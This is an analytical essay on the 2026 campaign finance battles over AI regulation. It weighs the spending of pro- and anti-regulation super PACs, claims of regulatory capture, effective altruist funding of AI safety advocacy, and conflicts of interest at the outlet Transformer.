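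The $28.4 million is easier to check. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence, found that by mid-2026 Think Big had spent over $15 million and American Mission over $8 million. Hashim and Irwin reported about $4.65 million more in spending in the month before their article, which brings the total close to their figure. If $75 million came in and $28.4 million went on elections, about $47 million should have remained. Sataua puts the network's cash at $34 million, more than Hashim does, perhaps because the figure covers more committees. The rest of the $47 million presumably paid for staff, consultants, policy advertising and state politics. The main super PAC, for example, sent $3 million to a committee in Florida.

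On these numbers, Hashim was right that donations had dried up. But "dire straits" was too strong for an organisation that still had at least $20 million three weeks before an election and chose not to spend heavily.

### Bores and the November elections

Hashim gave several reasons for the network's troubles. It had courted donors from both parties, then alienated some of them with partisan moves. A spokesman for Conway, a major Democratic donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network had also underestimated the opposition from OpenAI's staff and AI safety donors. Hashim thought its biggest mistake was failing to foresee that voters would demand regulation, which he said "no amount of PAC money can overcome".

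Bores's defeat is a weaker counterexample than it looks. He lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June after Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million against him. But Public First, the Anthropic-backed network, spent about $15 million on his behalf, so nearly two-thirds of the two networks' spending supported the losing candidate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim called the result "hardly a win for Leading the Future", and he was right about policy. But the race is poor evidence for his larger claim, because voters did not have to choose between a leading candidate who wanted regulation and one who opposed it.

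On the eve of that primary, Piper (2026) offered a more precise version of Hashim's argument in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Fairshake's attacks worked because few voters cared about crypto, so politicians lost nothing by dropping the subject. But voters increasingly care about AI, so an AI super PAC's attacks can draw attention to the cause they are meant to suppress. After he lost, Bores similarly told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

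Leading the Future largely avoided a clearer test in November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

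Money for stricter regulation did not reliably win either. In Florida's 25th District, Public First spent about $857,000 on a Republican who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat on whom Think Big had spent about $260,000. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First also backed a losing candidate in Alabama and opposed an incumbent who lost in Colorado.

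These results fit Hashim's view but do little to confirm it. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would therefore have lost regardless of who paid for their advertising. Ohio offers a better comparison, although the money there came from the crypto industry. Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won, though it was a better year for his party.

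Hashim's "no amount" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. He also listed the safety coalition's willingness to outspend Leading the Future among the network's problems, but that would hardly be a problem if money could not sway voters.

### SB 1047 and the direction of capture

If strict rules protected OpenAI from competition, its president would have had little commercial reason to give $25 million to a group that fights such rules. But Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, and the classic theory of capture predicts that the backers of small firms will resist rules that favour large ones, so its opposition is compatible with Sacks's charge against Anthropic.

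The fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is a better test because the largest companies had to take sides. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take steps against catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although many of its critics called it an attempt at regulatory capture by the developers it would have regulated. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after legislators took up its suggestions. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the three companies' opposition proved the critics "exactly wrong".

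He had a good case. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Such a bill would have been a poor way to crush start-ups. OpenAI's history also fits the capture theory poorly. Lapowsky recalls that Altman proposed licences for developers of large language models to the Senate in May 2023. Under the theory, an established firm should want such licences, but OpenAI then fought a milder bill. Still, the opposition of three companies shows only that those three expected the bill to hurt them. Anthropic's part in amending the bill is also the kind of influence that worries Stoller, even if the amendments were sensible. Hashim himself used the episode more narrowly in August 2025, as evidence that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned with misleading and false claims.

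Capture can also mean weak rules or none, as most of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 conference paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, private meetings with regulators and self-serving readings of existing law. The researchers found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications included the claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest requires a light touch. Leading the Future has used both. The researchers did not try to measure how much capture occurs, so their count can't show that companies block rules more often than they write them.

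Birhane and colleagues include companies that favour regulation in their criticism, counting Anthropic as part of "Big AI". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) likewise treats more than $180 million from both camps as a single effort by a few companies, executives and investors to choose the people who will regulate them. Hashim's reporting stresses how much the camps disagree about what the law should be, but that disagreement does little to address the complaint that AI companies have too much say in it.

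### Who spreads the industry-ploy claim?

Some of the same groups have helped to spread the claim that AI safety is a ploy. Tyler Johnston studied attacks on safety advocates after Coxon's resignation in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and published the study in the Substack newsletter Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks and sort their posts into nine lines of argument, such as that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Posts making each argument spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House or Innovation Council Action, a political group that Sacks supports.

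Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His evidence supports this on motive, since people with money at stake were promoting the claim. It is weaker on coordination, because a resignation thread with 173 million views would have set off a burst of criticism whether or not anyone organised it. Johnston also searched for accounts that were already making these arguments, so he can't say what share of all critics had industry ties. He acknowledges that some prominent critics had none, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

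Firmer evidence of concealment came in June, when Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts. The Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts days after OpenAI called on political groups to be honest about whom they represent.

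## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and who pays for Hashim's own publication?

Wealthy donors also pay people to warn about AI. In *2023*, a Techdirt article from December of that year, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher Sacks relied on for his claim of a billion-dollar campaign, estimated that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller sums came from other funds, including the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate and convicted fraudster. Weiss-Blatt used grantmakers' websites and public donation databases, and she left out work on nearer-term problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

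The rise from half a billion to more than a billion dollars is due in large part to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In a post on X, saved in the online collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that her $500 million total and another of $883 million had both left out the institute's $665 million. Adding it gave roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute's money presumably explains why Roytburg lists Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among the main donors, beside Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. That is hard to reconcile with the Techdirt article, in which Weiss-Blatt wrote that nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk. She also seems to be adding one organisation's wealth to grants that others had paid out. Recipients of Future Fund grants had to return some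 of that money after Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed.

Even the lower figure supports a serious complaint. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, recalls a Politico report that a group "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy had paid for fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the biggest donors, were also early investors in Anthropic, so they stood to profit from a company that might benefit from the rules. A senator who hears the same warning from a researcher, a campaigner and a staff member may think they reached it independently, even though money from the same fortune has supported all three.

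Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits, but this did not address the worry about independence. Adelstein replied that a serious risk is no less serious because some rich people agree about it. He is right, but a politician still needs to know how many independent opinions there are.

The better reply is that much of the money paid for research. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's support for AI safety research at $336 million. Sacks called the donors' spending "propaganda money", but that term doesn't fit the salary of someone who tests models. Critics' newer figures need similar care. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* says six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, but such grantmakers also spend heavily on global health and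 farm animal welfare.

### Paid influencers

Some of the newer spending does look like a publicity campaign. In April 2026, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post described how AI safety groups were recruiting online video makers, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI, a British non-profit, had drawn about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such projects. The Frame Fellowship required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society for eight weeks. At a Frame event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz said he had rescued a video about an Anthropic experiment by changing "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views.

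Sacks could fairly cite all of this. But the influencer campaigns are too recent to have created public fear of AI, since YouGov had already found widespread worry about human extinction in 2023. That year's open letters, which donor-funded groups organised, are more likely causes. Sponsorship also produced less agreement than one might expect. Hank Green, whose science show ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

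### Anthropic and the safety PACs

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network. In spring 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the network for not disclosing its other donors. As a 501(c)(4), Public First Action did not have to name its donors, and Anthropic was the only one on the public record. Anthropic had specified that its gift could not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million or more that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs must have come from donors whom voters could not identify. The article called this ironic for a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent.

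Transformer contrasted the network with Leading the Future, which it said disclosed all its donors. That was too generous, because money had reached Leading the Future's network through Delaware corporations. But the criticism of Public First was sound, and the sums soon grew as it campaigned for Bores. He was running for Congress, so other donors paid for Public First's campaign unless Anthropic had given more on looser terms. Anthropic's restriction also matters less than it seems to, because a group that can use one gift for staff and policy work can spend its other donations on elections.

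Some of those other donors are known. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four candidates, including Bores and the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

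In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener. A newer group, Guardrails Alliance, had announced $1.65 million in donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. Hashim wrote that some of the safety money came from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

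A defender of AI safety therefore can't deny that the industry is involved, and Hashim doesn't. He calls Public First "Anthropic-backed" in his own reporting. Anthropic and some employees of its main rival pay for campaigns to regulate AI, while the rival's president paid for a campaign against regulation. Critics are right that company money supports AI safety advocacy, but it supports the other side too.

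The link to the companies may also make safety groups timid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Tiku that helping AI companies is not why advocates raise the alarm. But he saw "a real risk" that many were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

### The coming wave of Anthropic money

Kokotajlo's worry will grow if Anthropic's staff become major philanthropists. Transformer's March article on their giving reported that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Forbes had estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. On those numbers, each pledge is worth about $5.4 billion and the seven together about $37.8 billion. Transformer called this nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley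 $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the grantmaker's lifetime total at $7 billion, which would make the multiple closer to five. The pledges are not legally binding.

Some of this money might go to groups that check Anthropic's work. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential outside reviewers. METR, which evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

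Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so its current budget does not depend on AI shares, but its growth may. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and Smith discussed an estimate that the planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, annual giving would rise by roughly $40 billion, though much of the increase would go to causes other than AI. Berger said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," but it hopes to advise some of the new donors.

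Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the July breach, had received $36 million from Coefficient. Redwood's successors may depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the value of the companies those successors investigate.

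This creates a different conflict of interest from the one Sacks described. If AI company wealth distorts the safety movement, it may well weaken the movement's demands. A long pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, and therefore the money available for safety work. Donors and recipients would both have a financial reason to prefer modest rules that let the company keep growing. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

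### What each side spends

Comparing Weiss-Blatt's billion with the $140 million that Leading the Future claimed sets about a decade of grants, many of them for research, against less than a year of political fundraising. The comparison also leaves out what AI companies spend on their image. OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a sum reportedly in the "low hundreds of millions", according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026). It is also giving $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers this part of its mission.

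| Type of spending | Supporters of stricter AI rules | Opponents of stricter rules, or AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elections, to mid-October 2026 | At least $23m: about $15m by Public First for Bores, plus $3m for Wiener, $4m by Tomorrow Together and $1.2m by Guardrails Alliance (Hashim and Irwin) | $28.4m by Leading the Future (Hashim and Irwin) |
| Lobbying and policy campaigns | Up to $20m from Anthropic through Public First Action (Transformer) | $10m campaign for preemption by Leading the Future and Build American AI |
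| Communication | $1.2m a year planned by the Future of Life Institute for video makers and other creators (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | "Low hundreds of millions" for TBPN (Semafor); $5m and $3m in credits for local news (Axios) |
| Research grants | $336m from Open Philanthropy (AlgorithmWatch) | No comparable total |

Both columns leave out some spending, such as Meta's own super PACs and Public First's spending in other races. The lobbying row covers only two funds and excludes the companies' own lobbyists. Still, the known election sums are fairly close, which fits Hashim's remark that the safety coalition was willing to outspend Leading the Future.

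The gap in research grants partly reflects what each side discloses. Philanthropists publish their grants, so Weiss-Blatt could add them up, while companies pay for research and lobbying out of general budgets that outsiders can't itemise. Some company money also goes to outside safety research, including grants from OpenAI. The TBPN purchase is hard to count as communication spending because OpenAI acquired a business as well as an audience. Without it, neither side's spending on communication looks enormous.

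### Who pays for Transformer

Hashim reports on these donors while depending on the largest of them, Coefficient Giving. Tarbell gave him a residency in 2024 that became a permanent job. A job advertisement signed by Hashim describes Transformer as an "editorially-independent project" of Tarbell (Transformer, 2026). He has also helped decide which other journalists Tarbell supports, first as its grants director and then as a judge. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* lists him on the panel for early 2026, with Casey Newton of Platformer, Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal and others.

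Tarbell's other funders include several names from Weiss-Blatt's map. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute (which Tallinn co-founded), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The first two gave between $100,000 and $1 million each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The list also includes ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander, who wrote the fullest rebuttal of the industry-ploy claim. At least one listed funder, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, comes from outside this network.

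Transformer says that its funders do not choose stories, review them or influence their conclusions, and that it discloses the relationship when it reports on a funder. It takes no advertising or sponsorship. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company. Staff need not disclose friendships, a significant exception in a field where many people know each other.

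Tarbell refuses corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI and personal gifts from their employees, which rules out a direct payment from Anthropic. But outside donors can now join Coefficient's funds, so a gift from an Anthropic co-founder could in principle reach Tarbell through Coefficient. If the expected increase in giving happens, Tarbell will need a rule for such indirect gifts.

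### The $7,600 article

In June 2026, The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* called Tarbell an "influence operation" that pays working journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article. It blamed Moskovitz's money for coverage that treats AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse".

The Dossier attributes the $7,600 average to Tarbell's public accounts but does not show the calculation. The figure is plausible, since Tarbell's fundraising page, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, gives a range of $1,000 to $15,000 per grant in 2025, with a midpoint of $8,000. The page puts the year's budget at $350,000 in one place and $400,000 in another, enough for 46 to 53 grants of $7,600. It also mentions more than 25 funded projects by September 2025, which is consistent with the average but does not confirm it.

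The description is more misleading than the number. A grant can cover travel, data and a whole team's work as well as a reporter's time, and one project may produce several articles. A freelancer who spent two months on an investigation could easily use up $7,600 without making a profit.

The Dossier's argument about selection is stronger. Tarbell can influence coverage by choosing whose reporting to fund, without changing anyone's copy, and its staff make the final decision when judges disagree. On its fundraising page, Tarbell lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the obstacles to good coverage, and says that AI should be covered with at least the urgency of climate change. An organisation with those aims is unlikely to fund many articles arguing that AI is a passing fad. But its 2026 grants also covered jobs, military uses and Chinese AI, and one suggested topic was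 how far public perceptions of AI differ from what it can do.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, had answered similar criticism in late 2025, after OpenAI complained to NBC News about a Tarbell fellow. The fellow had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, funded Tarbell, and NBC later added a disclosure. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles", and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Tani accepted that fellows had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had taken on a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement within weeks.

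### Funding and accuracy

OpenAI complained about who had funded the NBC article but, by Tani's account, did not dispute the reporting. Readers were entitled to know about the Future of Life Institute's money, but the legal threats were real regardless of who had paid to uncover them. A funding source is a reason to check a claim, but the check has to use documents, witnesses and data.

It is harder to show that money has changed coverage as a whole. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. But it did not compare them with articles by other technology reporters, who may have written about the same topics. Many of its examples, such as deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, concern present harms rather than human extinction.

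Some evidence suggests that Coefficient's money does not dictate conclusions. Epoch AI's *Our funding* records $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025. In June 2026, Epoch published its mixed review of Mythos, which gave Anthropic's critics some of their best material. Coefficient gave Epoch another $22.7 million in October. Transformer also criticised Public First's secrecy and reported on the conflicts of interest that Anthropic's donations could create, with disclosures about its own funders. These articles show that Transformer will embarrass its funders' allies, but they are weaker evidence that it would question the belief it shares with those funders, that advanced AI may pose risks to the whole of society.

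Hashim's figures on Leading the Future come mostly from public filings, so anyone who distrusts his funders can check them. His judgments are more open to suspicion of bias. His mistaken claim that the network was in "dire straits" leaned the way AI safety donors would presumably prefer, though a writer with his opinions might have made the same mistake without their money. Bias in the choice of subjects is the hardest to check, because an outsider would have to compare the pitches that Tarbell's judges funded with those they rejected.
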